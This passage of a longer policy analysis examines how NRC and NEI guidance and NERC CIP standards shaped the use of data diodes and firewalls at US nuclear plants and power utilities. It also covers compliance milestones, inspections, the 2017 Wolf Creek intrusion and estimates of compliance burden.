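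Waterfall's phrase "cyber-perimeter rules" is accurate, but those rules are only part of a plant's cyber security work, so a diode does not remove four-fifths of the whole. The 26 requirements make up part of one control, and the contents pages of NEI 08-09 list 138 controls, on subjects from passwords and staff training to backups and purchasing. The great majority of these controls apply whether the boundary device is a diode or a firewall.

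The figure of 21 out of 26 rules has also been applied to the wrong regulations. *Data Diodes and NERC CIP*, an article by another vendor, OPSWAT, that promises electric utilities a "fast pass to compliance", uses the figure in a sentence about the NERC CIP standards, with a note in brackets that it comes from "some NRC contexts". Those 26 rules are not in the CIP standards. Waterfall Security makes a separate claim for CIP in a paper on version 5 of the standards, which puts the exemption at nearly 40% of just over 100 requirements. That number is based on different definitions and needs to be checked separately.

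### Sending historian data to the business network

In one common case, a plant keeps its historian in Level 3, but engineers on the business network in Level 2 want last night's readings, so the plant keeps a copy of the historian there. Vendors sell this as a standard package. Owl Cyber Defense describes one at a coal plant that copies both the historian and live control data.

Suppose the plant first chooses a firewall. The perimeter model requires a deterministic device at this boundary, so the plant must instead describe an architecture closer to the safety-only model and put the firewall's criteria in its plan. Its engineers then write a rule that lets the historian reach the replica on one port and blocks everything else. Because the database replies to each transfer, they also need a proxy to receive the data and keep the replies from travelling directly back into Level 3. They set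 up a dedicated management connection and a central log server, synchronise the clocks, test the setup and document the results.

Once the firewall is running, the plant has to update it every 92 days. (NEI's wording doesn't make clear whether this means the software, the rules or both.) Each change to the rules also requires a new analysis and test. If the database vendor moves its product to a different port, for example, the plant has to analyse, test and document a rule change that would take an ordinary office a few minutes.

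The template allows a task to run late by up to a quarter of its interval, so the 92 days can stretch to 115, though the plant may not use the extra time routinely. A licensee can also set a different interval if it can justify the choice from its operating history, industry experience or a recognised standard. NEI's earlier draft had left such intervals to each plant's "risk assessment". The NRC listed 34 sections that used the term, including the one on boundary devices, and asked how a plant would carry out the assessment. NEI then agreed to put a fixed interval in each control and let licensees argue for a different one, so a plant that wanted to do less had to justify it.

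If the plant chooses a diode, its plan needs one line about the boundary. Engineers install the gateway and trace the fibre to confirm the direction of flow. No database reply has to cross the link, so the handshake problem does not arise, and the plant has no rule set to write, test or update every 92 days.

| Task | Firewall | Data diode |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the boundary in the plan | Criteria for the data-flow rules | One line |
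| Before use | Write and test the rules; add a proxy, log server and management connection | Install the gateway and check the fibre |
| Every 31 days | Review the audit records of critical digital assets; look for unauthorised connections | The same |
| Every 92 days | Update the firewall | No equivalent requirement |
| After a rule change | Analyse and test again | No rules to change |
| At least every 24 months | Verify that the controls are still in place | The same |
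| Bringing in software | Follow a documented validation procedure | The same, with no online route |

A plant that installs a diode still has a lot of security work to do. NEI's definition of a critical digital asset includes equipment that protects a critical system or provides a path to one, so the gateway's inner server would probably qualify. The plant would then have to manage the server's accounts, logs and software accordingly. Staff must also carry software updates to the protected side by hand and check them for malicious code before installing them.

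A firewall's flexibility normally makes up for its upkeep, since it can let a vendor log in remotely or bring updates in over the network. The template removes most of that benefit by allowing only one-way direct flow to lower levels, restricting remote access and requiring special justification for anything that communicates inwards. A protected machine must also get its time from a source at least as well protected as itself, so even with a firewall the plant could not use the business network's time server. A licensee that met all 21 requirements would have a firewall that behaved much like a diode, but would have to keep demonstrating that it did.

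The guidance made the diode simpler to justify, but not necessarily cheaper. By Scott's 2015 figures, an industrial gateway cost around a hundred times as much as a basic firewall, and a plant would need years of saved staff time to recover the difference. Including the price of the additional equipment that a compliant firewall needs would reduce the gap.

### How the guidance became binding

The guidance itself was voluntary, but it became binding once the NRC had reviewed each plant's plan and written the approved version into the plant's licence.

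The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cyber Security Plan* (November 2010), a chapter of the manual its staff use to assess applications, explains how they reviewed these plans. A plan was acceptable if it agreed with the template in Regulatory Guide 5.71, the latest NRC-approved version of NEI 08-09, or other NRC-approved guidelines. Reviewers worked through a checklist and could accept each item, accept it with a request for more information, or reject it. They also had lists of the guidance's intervals to compare with those in the plan. An applicant that departed from the manual's criteria had to identify the differences and explain why its alternative met the regulations.

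A licensee could therefore still design its own approach, but it would have been the only one to do so. The review also covered the programme but not the design of the equipment, so a reviewer who reached the line about a data diode checked only that the plant had committed to an acceptable boundary.

Once approved, the plan "becomes part of the site's operating license and is enforceable", according to the *Backgrounder on Cyber Security* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Cooper Nuclear Station in Nebraska applied in July 2010, three months after Revision 6 appeared, and sent three supplementary letters before the NRC approved its plan in 2011. In the licence amendment, the NRC noted that the change was consistent with NEI 08-09 Revision 6 and added a condition requiring the company to "fully implement and maintain in effect all provisions" of the plan. That year the NRC also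 put essentially the same condition into the licences for Point Beach in Wisconsin and Seabrook in New Hampshire, in each case with a schedule for carrying out the work.

Because the template adopts Appendices D and E by reference, the licence condition covered much more than the plan's own text. A plant with a firewall on one of its boundaries had committed to the NRC that it would meet the 21 requirements, including the update every 92 days, while a plant whose plan named a data diode had committed to having one.

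That promise was easier to make than to withdraw. A licensee may revise its plan without asking the NRC first only if the revision does not make the plan less effective. Otherwise it needs another licence amendment. In a later letter about changes that NEI had proposed, the NRC reminded licensees that they were responsible for keeping their plans from becoming weaker. A company could readily pass this test if it wanted to replace a firewall with a diode, but if it wanted to replace a diode with a firewall, perhaps to give a turbine manufacturer remote access, it would find it hard to argue that the plant was as well protected as before.

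The 2010 wording has therefore outlasted the circumstances in which NEI and the NRC negotiated it. InfraShield (2026), a nuclear cyber security company, reports that the NRC has approved Revision 7 of NEI 08-09 for licensees that choose to adopt it, with the Salem, Hope Creek and Prairie Island plants among the first. Each plant must still ensure that the change does not weaken the plan already in its licence.

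## Installing and inspecting data diodes at nuclear plants, 2011 to 2017

During 2011 the NRC wrote approved cyber security plans into plants' licences, and licensees had to start building the network boundaries they had promised. By then the agency had decided that more equipment belonged behind those boundaries, and had agreed with the industry on a schedule that put building them ahead of most other work.

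### Turbines and pumps come under the nuclear rule

Much of the equipment in a nuclear plant, including the turbine, the generator, and the pumps and condensers that serve them, does about the same job as it would in a coal plant. Engineers call this non-nuclear equipment the balance of plant. The 2009 rule covers equipment important to safety, but it did not specify how much of the balance of plant qualified.

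On 21 October 2010 the Commission, the appointed panel that heads the NRC, decided that the rule covers balance-of-plant equipment with "a nexus to radiological health and safety". According to the NRC's draft guide *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), the decision moved this equipment from FERC's cyber security rules to the NRC's rule, and licensees revised their plans to include it.

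As Beltz (2011) explained in *Point Beach Nuclear Plant, Units 1 and 2*, the NRC's staff tested for a "nexus" by asking whether the equipment could directly or indirectly affect reactivity, which determines whether the chain reaction speeds up or slows down. The test is broad enough to include the turbine's controls, because the reactor has to cut its power or shut down if a fault in them stops the turbine from taking steam. The staff classed equipment that met this test as important to safety, and Regulatory Guide 5.71 puts important-to-safety equipment in Level 4, the most protected part of the network.

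The decision probably increased demand for diodes in particular, not just for isolation. A safety system can often do without a network connection, but engineers and managers on the business network want the turbine's temperatures and output every day. Once the turbine's computers had to sit behind the boundary, the plant needed a way to send those readings across it. At the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, staff kept balance-of-plant equipment, along with the safety and security systems, behind one-way links or air gaps, according to *License Amendment Request* (Dent, 2017), a letter to the NRC from the plant's vice president.

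Licensees had already submitted their plans when the Commission made its decision. Point Beach applied on 8 July 2010 and D.C. Cook, in Michigan, on 19 July, and both sent the NRC a revised scope in spring 2011. At that stage the decision required only some redrafting, and the work on the equipment came later.

### Seven tasks by the end of 2012

Plants differed widely in how long they needed to comply with the whole rule, because each had its own technical problems. The NRC's staff therefore worked out seven interim milestones with the industry, and each licensee committed itself to meeting them by 31 December 2012. The eighth milestone was full compliance, on a date specific to each plant. The NRC's *Description of Milestones 1 – 8* sets out the tasks:

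1. Form a cyber security team from operations, security, engineering, information technology and emergency preparedness.
2. Identify the plant's critical systems and critical digital assets.
3. Install protective devices between lower and higher security levels.
4. Control the use of thumb drives, laptops and portable test equipment.
5. Watch for signs of tampering.
6. Apply security controls to a small set of assets that could affect critical safety equipment.
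7. Start checking that those controls work.
8. Apply all the controls in the plan to all the critical digital assets.

NEI sent the NRC a model schedule on 28 February 2011, and the agency replied the next day that it had no technical objection. The wording of the third milestone varied. In the licence amendment for D.C. Cook that July, the NRC gave the task as "Install a deterministic one-way device between lower level devices and higher level devices", which did not appear to allow a firewall. In its general description of the milestones, however, the NRC wrote that the devices could be "either firewalls or deterministic diodes".

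The two versions may differ less than they seem to. Both model networks in NEI 08-09 use a deterministic device at one boundary and a firewall at another, so the looser wording may cover both boundaries. Even so, a plant could report the third milestone as complete without buying a diode.

The schedule gave licensees little time to design their own solutions. D.C. Cook had 17 months between the approval of its plan and the deadline. But it made sense to secure the boundary early, because one device protects everything behind it. The eighth milestone, by contrast, required plants to assess their equipment piece by piece. The NRC put the number of controls at about 147 (the contents pages of NEI 08-09 list 138). NEI (2017) reported in NEI 13-10, a guide to applying the controls, that plants had identified "many hundreds if not thousands" of critical digital assets, including plants with no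 digital safety systems. A plant with 1,000 assets would have had up to 147,000 combinations of asset and control to consider. In 2014 the industry petitioned the NRC to narrow the rule.

The NRC told all operating plants that any change to the schedule needed its prior approval. D.C. Cook's owner had described several of the dates as "regulatory commitments", which in NRC practice a licensee can change by itself, but the NRC rejected that description. It was more flexible about the content of the milestones. For the sixth, it let D.C. Cook apply only the technical controls and leave the operational and management controls for later, because it judged that the plant's existing programmes would protect it in the meantime. Entergy, which owned Pilgrim, obtained a revision of the same milestone there in November 2012, seven weeks before the deadline.

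Full compliance took much longer. According to *A 7-step checklist for nuclear cybersecurity readiness*, a guide by the consultancy Booz Allen, all 61 of the country's operating plants had deadlines in 2017. Some of these dates were extensions. At Vermont Yankee, another Entergy plant, the NRC had already amended the schedule in 2014 and 2016. In *License Amendment Request*, Boyle (2017), the plant's director of decommissioning, asked to move the final date again, from December 2017 to July 2019. The NRC agreed, as Faher (2017) reported for the news site VTDigger, and Vermont's public service commissioner accepted that the delay was not a significant safety concern.

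Vermont Yankee shut down for good in December 2014, and Pilgrim was due to follow by June 2019. Entergy argued for both plants that it would be wasteful to finish work on computers it would soon retire. It promised to keep the first seven milestones in force, including the isolated boundary.

### Links that had to stay two-way

Some equipment would not work behind a diode. In March 2017, after workshops that NRC staff observed, NEI (2017) proposed corrections to its 2010 template in an addendum. It had found that the template's two model networks put the security force's telephones and radios in Levels 3 and 4, where an air gap or a one-way device would cut them off from the outside. Guards must be able to talk to the local police, and they use the plant's ordinary telephone system to reach the control room from areas where radios are not allowed. NEI proposed to let this equipment communicate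 in both directions and to protect it with other controls.

NEI was right about the telephones. The rule requires plants to protect their emergency communications with the outside, and a telephone that can only send is of little use for that.

The addendum's other example, the plant process computer, is harder to judge. It collects data from across the plant, and at some plants it needs two-way communication with safety equipment. NEI argued that the safety equipment "inherits" the protection of the diode that separates the plant computer from the business network. An intrusion detection system between the computer and the safety equipment would add a second layer of protection.

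This arrangement has the same weakness as the perimeter model, because only software would protect the safety equipment if an attacker infected the plant computer through a maintenance laptop.

NEI also admitted that the template contradicted itself: it let a licensee justify some inward communication but elsewhere prohibited all of it. NEI wrote that the prohibition "restricts the interface to a data diode". It raised the problem partly because it feared that inspectors would apply the text as written. Most of the plants were supposed to have finished their boundaries more than four years earlier.

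### What the inspectors checked

The NRC inspected the work in three phases, described in its *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10 Cybersecurity* (2026). In the first, inspectors checked the seven interim milestones. They verified that the licensee had a qualified team, had identified its critical systems and assets, and had separated the higher security levels from the lower ones as its plan described. They also checked the controls on portable media and whether the plant's insider-threat programme now included people who worked with protected computers.

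Inspectors therefore compared each network with the licensee's own plan. If the plan specified a data diode between Levels 2 and 3, they had to confirm that it was installed.

In the second phase, inspectors returned to check whether licensees had corrected the deficiencies found in the first. The third phase began in 2017 and covered full compliance.

The inspection of Pilgrim's interim milestones ended on 30 January 2015. Dent wrote that the NRC classed its findings as green, the lowest of its four colour ratings, and as non-cited, meaning it issued no formal notice of violation. The NRC also exercised "enforcement discretion", choosing not to take the action that a violation would normally bring. Entergy sent the NRC its response to the violations in August 2016. Entergy's own quality auditors had reviewed the programme every year since 2013 and reported nothing significant.

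Pilgrim is only one plant, and Dent had reason to present its record well because he was asking the NRC for more time. He also did not describe the violations. The guidance that the industry and the NRC revised during these years is better evidence of where plants had difficulty. Much of it concerned which emergency-planning and balance-of-plant devices counted as critical and how to document the controls on each. Boundary hardware raised fewer such questions, although the contradiction in NEI's template could have led to a dispute at any plant with a two-way link between levels.

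### How many diodes, and at what cost

Since every licensee had committed to the third milestone, every operating plant should have had a protected boundary by the start of 2013. That doesn't show how many diodes the plants installed. Dent and Boyle both reported that their plants had completed the modifications needed to isolate the critical assets in Levels 3 and 4, but they described the result as "one-way or air-gapped", so each plant may have used diodes for some links and disconnected others. Neither named a manufacturer or a price. The NRC also withheld parts of Point Beach's application as security-related, which may well have included details of the plant's boundary.

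As a rough estimate, one unit at each of the 61 plants would have cost about $6 million in total at Scott's 2015 price of $100,000 or more for an industrial gateway. A plant with several reactors or separate networks might have needed more than one unit, while a plant that chose air gaps would have needed none. Scott's price was for industry in general and did not include the engineering reviews and paperwork required for any change at a nuclear plant. Even if the true cost were five times as high, it would be about $500,000 per plant, a small sum for a company that runs a reactor.

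Entergy's requests suggest that the asset-by-asset work of the eighth milestone cost more than the diodes. At two plants that were closing, Entergy was willing to maintain the boundary but did not want to spend money on that work. The boundary was already in place, and keeping it cost less than building it. Still, a plant buys a diode once, whereas it must assess, document and periodically check a thousand assets for as long as they remain in service.

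### The intrusion at Wolf Creek

In May 2017 hackers broke into the business network of the company that runs the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas. The fullest official account is the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2021), which makes detailed allegations against three officers of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB).

The hackers posed as a controls engineer looking for work. On 5 May, after one of them had researched the company, they sent a fake résumé to seven Wolf Creek employees within about five minutes. When someone opened the document, the computer tried to fetch a file from a server the hackers controlled, which sent them the user's name and a scrambled version of the password. The hackers could then try to recover the password by guessing.

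They first logged in to an employee's account on 11 May and within minutes stored a program there that let them run commands on the company's computers. They used the account dozens of times over the following week, collected more passwords, and moved to a second employee's account, which they used until 29 May.

In the same campaign, the hackers sent emails to more than 3,300 accounts at over 500 companies and other organisations. Many recipients in the United States opened the attachment, but in most cases either firewalls blocked the resulting file-sharing traffic from reaching the internet, or the companies dealt with the activity before the hackers could use the passwords. An ordinary firewall rule on outgoing traffic therefore did much to protect the business networks.

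According to the official accounts, the hackers did not reach the plant's control systems. The Justice Department said Wolf Creek's business network was "not directly connected" to any industrial control devices. Good Morning America's *Hackers targeting power plants warn FBI Homeland Security* reported that a company spokesperson went further, telling ABC News that the safety and control systems had no connection to the business network or the internet.

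When Markey, by then a senator, asked about the wider campaign, the NRC gave a similar account. In August 2017 the agency confirmed that attackers had targeted the business networks of several reactor licensees, according to *Action taken after nuclear cyber intrusion, NRC tells Congress* (Sobczak, 2017). It said the attackers had not affected any safety, security or emergency function, but might have seen sensitive information, such as data about nuclear personnel. It did not disclose how many plants had been hit. In March 2018 the NRC said that corporate networks at some of the country's 99 licensed reactors had been affected, according to *U.S. says Russian hack did not compromise power grid, plants* (PBS, 2018).

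None of these accounts mentions a data diode or describes an attempt to cross from the business network into the plant. The spokesperson's statement suggests an air gap, while the Justice Department's word "directly" would also fit a one-way gateway that copied plant data to the business network. Wolf Creek is good evidence that separating the two networks limits the damage when attackers compromise the business network, but the incident did not test a diode.

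### Ways around the diode

Plants behind a diode have to bring in software updates on portable media, so licensees had to control those media while they built the boundary. Pilgrim and Vermont Yankee set up scanning kiosks, standalone computers that check a drive for malicious code before anyone connects it to plant equipment. Pilgrim kept separate kiosks and drives for each security level, so that a drive used on a less protected network would not end up in a more protected one. It also transferred files on what Dent called "passive media", presumably discs, which have no electronics for an attacker to reprogram.

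The fourth milestone also covered the laptops and portable equipment that technicians use to maintain and test critical assets. These are harder to control than drives because a technician has to connect the laptop to the asset and often change the asset's settings. An infected laptop therefore has the kind of access that the diode blocks from outside.

Equipment and software from suppliers present a different problem, because malicious code may arrive in a product the plant has good reason to trust. The Justice Department alleges that in an earlier phase of the same Russian campaign, between 2013 and 2014, the hackers broke into a manufacturer of control systems and hid a program called Havex in its software, which customers then downloaded and installed. Investigators found a compromised update on a control device at an American power plant, though it is unclear from the indictment whether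 the plant was nuclear. Using this and other methods, the hackers installed malware on more than 17,000 devices in the United States and abroad.

A diode would not have kept Havex out of a plant whose staff carried in the infected update, and a scanning kiosk would have caught it only if the scanner already recognised the code. The diode would still have made Havex much less useful to the people who sent it. Havex was designed to contact their servers and give them continuing access, but the one-way link would have blocked any instructions they sent back. An attacker who wanted to damage a plant behind a diode would have had to write the whole attack into the code in advance, without exploring the network first or correcting mistakes.

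The interim milestones did not specifically address suppliers. NEI 08-09 treats purchasing as one of the operational and management controls, which D.C. Cook had permission to defer until full compliance. A plant could therefore have finished its network boundary several years before it finished its checks on what it bought.

The fifth milestone relied more on people than on technology to guard against insiders. Security officers looked for signs of tampering on their regular rounds, and some plants put tamper-evident tape on equipment. Licensees also extended their insider mitigation programmes, which screen and observe workers with sensitive access, to staff who worked on protected computers. These measures could catch someone who opened a cabinet or plugged in an unfamiliar device, but they were less likely to catch an authorised engineer who made a harmful change during routine work,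 which a diode would not have stopped either.

### What the lack of known breaches proves

The NRC told Markey in 2017 that, since its 2015 reporting rule, no licensee had notified it of a cyber attack penetrating a safety, security or emergency function at an operating plant. There are several problems with crediting the diodes for this.

The period was short, and known attacks on plant networks were rare before it. Of the incidents in the 2000s that influenced the rule, only the Slammer infection at Davis-Besse involved malicious software. If American plants together would have suffered one such infection every ten years without new protection, the expected number in five years would be 0.5, and the chance of having none would be e^−0.5, or about 61%. Five years without an infection would be the most likely outcome even if diodes did nothing. The rate is a guess based on one event, and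 hackers became more capable over the period, which would make a clean record somewhat stronger evidence that diodes helped.

The NRC could also count only what plants detected and reported. NEI acknowledged in its 2017 addendum that licensees were generally unable to run meaningful automated vulnerability scans on working plant equipment, because a scan might disrupt it. They relied on assessments and vendors' notices instead. Malicious code that lay dormant on a control computer might have gone undetected for a long time.

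It is also unclear how hard anyone tried to get in. The Justice Department says the Russian hackers wanted lasting access that would let their government damage energy systems "if it wished". Hackers with that aim might stop at the business network for months while they collected passwords and studied the company.

Nobody can tell from the record what each security measure prevented, because plants adopted several at once. By the end of 2012, all plants were supposed to have one-way or otherwise protected boundaries, controls on portable media, inspections for tampering and extra protection for their most important equipment. No group of similar plants was left unprotected for comparison, and there are no separate results for plants that used diodes, air gaps or firewalls.

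## How grid security standards came to favour one-way links, 2006 to 2026

The NRC and NEI named data diodes in their guidance as a simple way to protect a nuclear plant's network boundary. NERC's standards for the high-voltage grid instead base a utility's security requirements partly on the kind of network links its equipment has, so utilities with fewer two-way links have fewer rules to follow. This helped the makers of data diodes, although NERC does not seem to have had the devices in mind when its board adopted the first CIP standards in 2006.

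### The routable protocol test

The first eight CIP standards gained legal force through FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008), an order of 18 January 2008. In the first three versions, a utility used its own risk assessment to pick out its critical assets, such as large power plants, control centres and substations (the sites where power lines meet and the voltage changes). It then listed the computers essential to running them. According to TIBCO's *CIP-002*, a software company's copy of the standard, a computer counted as a "Critical Cyber Asset" only if it met at least one of these conditions:

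- It used a routable protocol to communicate outside the electronic security perimeter, the boundary around the protected network.
- It used a routable protocol inside a control centre.
- Someone could dial into it over a telephone line.

A routable protocol, of which the Internet Protocol (IP) is the main example, puts an address on each packet so that equipment along the way can forward it from one network to another. Older control equipment often instead uses a serial link, which carries data over a dedicated line between two devices.

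The test was a reasonable guide to risk, since a device at the end of a serial line is much harder for an attacker to reach from the internet. But a site with no Critical Cyber Assets had hardly any duties under the standards, and that included any substation that met none of the three conditions.

Alrich (2016), in *Is NERC CIP Hindering Innovation?*, a blog post by a consultant who specialises in the standards, describes a talk in which Tobias Whitney of NERC acknowledged that some utilities had put off installing routable links to their substations and a few had removed existing ones. These utilities then had to send a technician to the substation to install every software patch, but considered this cheaper than compliance. Alrich doubted that NERC had intended this when it wrote the provision.

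### CAN-0024 and the meaning of "routable"

Utilities in those years could not be sure that installing a data diode would help them under this test, because the test's wording did not distinguish between directions of communication. A plant that sent readings out through a diode was still communicating outside its perimeter.

On 15 December 2011, NERC issued CAN-0024, "CIP-002 R3 Routable Protocols and Data Diode Devices". This was a Compliance Application Notice, a type of document NERC used to tell auditors how to apply a standard. The vendor Waterfall announced it a week later in PR Newswire's *NERC Recognizes Security of Unidirectional Communications* (2011). According to the version in the trade magazine T&D World, published under the same title, the notice covered when auditors should treat one-way communication as non-routable, meaning that it does not use IP or a comparable wide-area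 protocol.

NERC's decision was narrower than the endorsement Waterfall's headline implied. SCADAhacker's *Guidance for Unidirection, Routable Communications* (2012), which announced a webinar that included Waterfall, explains that under the notice some diode installations count as using routable protocols and others do not. In some cases, this determined which computers were Critical Cyber Assets.

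One-way hardware was therefore not enough, because the protocol on the link also mattered. A simple diode that forwarded ordinary IP packets with their addresses intact would presumably have counted as routable. A utility could more plausibly argue that a gateway that stripped the addresses was not. The vendor Owl describes such a design in its half of *Why Consider Data Diodes for Substations?* (Jensen, 2021), a joint presentation with a federal utility. Owl's equipment removes the packet headers, sends only the contents across the gap, and builds new packets on the other side. This design could help only with the first of the three conditions. A control centre that used IP internally had Critical Cyber Assets whatever it installed at its boundary.

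CAN-0024 was advice to auditors and could not change the standard. Alrich explains that under NERC's rules, only a formal request for interpretation or a proposal to rewrite the standard could officially settle what it meant, and either could take years. A utility that relied on CAN-0024 could expect its auditor to follow the notice, but it had no legal exemption.

Version 5 of the standards replaced the requirement that CAN-0024 interpreted, so the notice has not applied since 1 July 2016. In 2021 Owl was still advertising that diodes could keep equipment out of the category of Critical Cyber Assets, although that category had disappeared five years earlier.

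### Version 5 and two-way access

FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2012) approved version 4 but gave NERC until 31 March 2013 to submit a more complete successor. Version 4 never took effect. FERC approved version 5 in November 2013 and let utilities move to it directly from version 3, with compliance required from 1 July 2016.

NERC's *CIP v6 Updates* describes the move from Critical Cyber Assets to BES Cyber Systems as one of the fundamental differences in version 5. A BES Cyber System is a group of computers that performs a reliability task for the bulk electric system. Utilities rate each one as high, medium or low impact according to how badly its loss or misuse could affect the grid, and the rating determines which security controls apply (Federal Register, 2024). For a generating plant, the usual threshold for medium impact is control of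 1,500 megawatts.

A system therefore has a rating whether or not it has any network links. But many of the requirements apply to a medium-impact system only if it has "external routable connectivity", which NERC defined as the ability to reach the system from outside its perimeter through a "bi-directional routable protocol connection".

The word "bi-directional" made diodes much easier to justify than they had been under CAN-0024. If a diode is the only link between a system and the outside, nobody can reach the system through a two-way connection, whatever protocol the diode carries. NERC left "routable" undefined, which Alrich, in *Back to the “Definitions Wars”?*, calls one of the biggest problems utilities faced as they prepared for version 5. The missing definition matters a great deal for serial links and for devices that convert between serial and IP, but much less for diodes, which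 don't meet the "bi-directional" requirement.

Version 5 also reduced the regulatory benefit of disconnecting. Under version 3, a substation could avoid almost all of the rules by removing its routable link, but a medium-impact system without external routable connectivity still has to meet roughly half the version 5 requirements that would otherwise apply.

A plant behind a diode still needs a security perimeter. Texas RE (2024), the regional body that audits utilities in most of Texas, summarises the two basic rules: equipment that uses a routable protocol must be inside a perimeter, and external routable connectivity must pass through an identified access point. The second rule applies only to two-way links.

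### A plant that sends turbine data to the manufacturer

Suppose a plant has three 600-megawatt generating units and one control system that can affect all of them. Because the system can affect 1,800 megawatts, it is medium impact. The turbine manufacturer wants continuous temperature and vibration readings so that its engineers can spot a failing bearing.

With a firewall, a server at the plant opens a connection to the manufacturer and sends the readings. Replies come back over the same connection, so the control system very probably has external routable connectivity, even if the plant never lets the manufacturer log in. A unidirectional gateway instead sends the readings to a replica server outside the perimeter, and the manufacturer connects to the replica.

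NERC divides most CIP requirements into numbered parts and states which systems each part covers. The table shows how the standards in force from July 2016 apply to this plant, assuming it has no dial-up lines and no other two-way link.

| Standard | Parts that fall away with a diode | Parts that apply with either device |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-004, staff | 2.1–2.3 training; 3.1–3.5 background checks; 4.1–4.4 authorising and reviewing access; 5.1–5.3 removing access | 1.1 security awareness |
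| CIP-005, network perimeter | 1.2 access point; 2.1–2.3 remote access | 1.1 perimeter |
| CIP-006, physical security | 1.2 and 1.4–1.9 entry controls, alarms and logs; 2.1–2.3 visitors; 3.1 testing | 1.1 basic limits on physical access |
| CIP-007, system security | 1.1 open ports; 4.2 security alerts; 5.1 authentication; 5.3 shared accounts; 5.6 password changes | 2.1–2.4 patches; 3.1–3.3 malicious code; 4.1 event logs; 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 accounts and passwords |
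| CIP-008, incident response | None | 1.1–1.4, 2.1–2.3, 3.1–3.2 |
| CIP-009, recovery | None | 1.1–1.3, 1.5 |
| CIP-010, changes and vulnerabilities | None | 1.1–1.4, 3.1, 3.4, and requirement 4 on portable equipment |
| CIP-011, information protection | None | 1.1–1.2, 2.1–2.2 |
| Total | 35 | 38 |

The table leaves out part 1.3 of CIP-005, which requires the plant to write rules for the traffic at each access point and to block everything else. This part clearly applies to the firewall. It applies to the gateway only if the gateway counts as an access point, and NERC's definition at the time referred to "routable communication" without mentioning direction. The earlier question about CAN-0024 therefore remains open on this narrow point.

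The plant therefore has 74 parts to meet with a firewall and 38 or 39 with a diode.

Jensen works for the Western Area Power Administration (WAPA), a federal agency that runs transmission lines in the western states. In 2021 Jensen reported that external routable connectivity would add 37 CIP requirements to the equipment in WAPA's substations. The presentation does not list them, but the total supports the count of 35 in the table, since two more parts that depend on this connectivity, both about vendors' remote access, had taken effect in 2020.

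### Testing the vendor's percentage

Waterfall Security claims that its gateways exempt a utility from nearly 40% of just over 100 requirements. The total is about right, since the ten standards have about 104 parts, including those for high-impact systems and control centres. But the 35 parts counted here are only 34% of 104, or 35% with the doubtful part 1.3, so "just over a third" would be fairer than "nearly 40%".

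No single plant has to meet all 104, however. The diode removes 47% of the 74 parts that apply to the plant in the example. The share falls to about 42% after adding about nine general duties that apply in any case, such as classifying equipment and approving policies. Waterfall's figure therefore slightly overstates the share for the rulebook as a whole, but it is a little too low for the customer most likely to buy a gateway.

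The number of parts that no longer apply is a poor measure of the work a plant saves. Some of them are laborious, such as checking seven years of criminal history for everyone with access and starting to remove access as soon as someone leaves. But a company that also owns a control centre has to run those programmes anyway, so it saves only the work of extending them to one more site. Some of the heaviest work remains, because the plant must still look for new security patches every 35 days, and with a diode in place its staff have to carry the patches in by hand.

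The gateway also adds equipment to maintain. Its inner server connects to the protected network, so it falls under the same rules on patching, malicious code and configuration changes as the other devices on that network.

All of this depends on the control system having no other routable link to the outside. If the grid operator sends output targets to the same system over an IP link, the system has external routable connectivity even if the turbine data leaves through a diode, and the 35 parts apply again. To avoid this, the plant would have to receive its targets over a serial line or by telephone, or put the diode around a smaller group of equipment that does not need them.

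### An incentive with limits

A utility can keep its firewall without breaking any CIP rule, provided it meets the additional parts. Vendors have sometimes suggested otherwise. Owl Cyber Defense (2019) lists "disconnecting BES Cyber Systems from external connections" among the requirements of CIP-005 in a product guide, and states on one of its slides in the 2021 presentation that CIP "prohibits external connectivity" into a substation's control network. These claims are wrong, because the requirement to route external connectivity through an access point would make no sense if NERC had prohibited it.

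Utilities can also remove a diode more easily than nuclear plants can. A nuclear licensee that named a diode in its cyber security plan must show that replacing it would not weaken the plan. A utility under CIP can replace its diode with a firewall at any time, as long as it is ready to meet the other 35 parts on the day the two-way link goes live.

Control centres gain little from a diode. They send commands to power plants and substations and receive measurements back, and a one-way link cannot do both. Most large ones are also rated high impact, and nearly all the requirements apply to high-impact systems whether or not they have external routable connectivity. A control centre may still want a diode to copy data to its business network. Owl describes a large energy company that did this with historian, database and file-transfer traffic, and says it did not change the company's compliance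 status.

One possible compromise is a pair of diodes pointing in opposite directions. Jensen listed "bidirectional diodes" as an option to consider for WAPA substations that already had two-way links. The pair can filter data more strictly than an ordinary firewall, but it lets data in, so it loses the physical guarantee that no data can enter through the link. An auditor could also reasonably treat the two links as one bi-directional connection.

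### Cheaper ways to avoid the requirements

Under the definition, a utility benefits from having no two-way routable link, whether or not it uses a diode. The cheapest option is to have no outside link, and many substations had none. A utility could also keep an existing serial line, which carries both data and commands without a routable protocol. For a substation that needs only a few measurements and an occasional command to open a breaker, a serial line may be more useful than a diode.

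The weak point was the serial converter, a small device that a utility can place at the substation to receive IP traffic from outside and pass it on over a short serial cable. The protected equipment then has a serial connection, but someone far away may still be able to reach it over IP. In guidance for low-impact systems, NERC's *CIP-003-7 Supplemental Material* shows a converter that only continues the communication session from outside, and says the utility should control access to it as it would for any other routable link.

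Large power plants could also lower their rating by segmenting their control networks. As Waterfall Security (2015) explains, a site has no medium-impact systems if each segment has a strong perimeter and none can influence more than 1,500 megawatts. In the example above, the company could give one of the three units its own control system. The remaining shared system would then control 1,200 megawatts, and both systems would be low impact.

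Such a split can be expensive because the units may share more than computers. Waterfall mentions plants that were duplicating their air compressors, which power pneumatic equipment, and the associated controls for every unit. But low-impact systems, in Waterfall's words, "cost much less to administer", and that saving lasts. A fault in one compressor can also no longer stop the entire site. Waterfall had an interest in such splits, since a divided plant has more boundaries on which to install gateways, but the rule does not prevent a utility from using firewalls there.

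A large plant could therefore install a diode, which removes roughly half of the requirements, or split its control systems, which removes almost all of them. Splitting would have been the obvious choice for a plant whose units already had separate controls.

### How widely utilities adopted diodes

Most of the evidence on adoption comes from companies that sell the equipment. Waterfall said in its 2011 announcement that "many" conventional power plants under NERC's rules used its gateways, as did most of the companies that generate nuclear power in North America. In 2013, Ginter described extensive use at both kinds of plant. By 2021, Owl reported more than 100 installations on the bulk electric system. Owl also advertises a case in which an American utility used small diodes to send substation data to its corporate users and complied with version 5.

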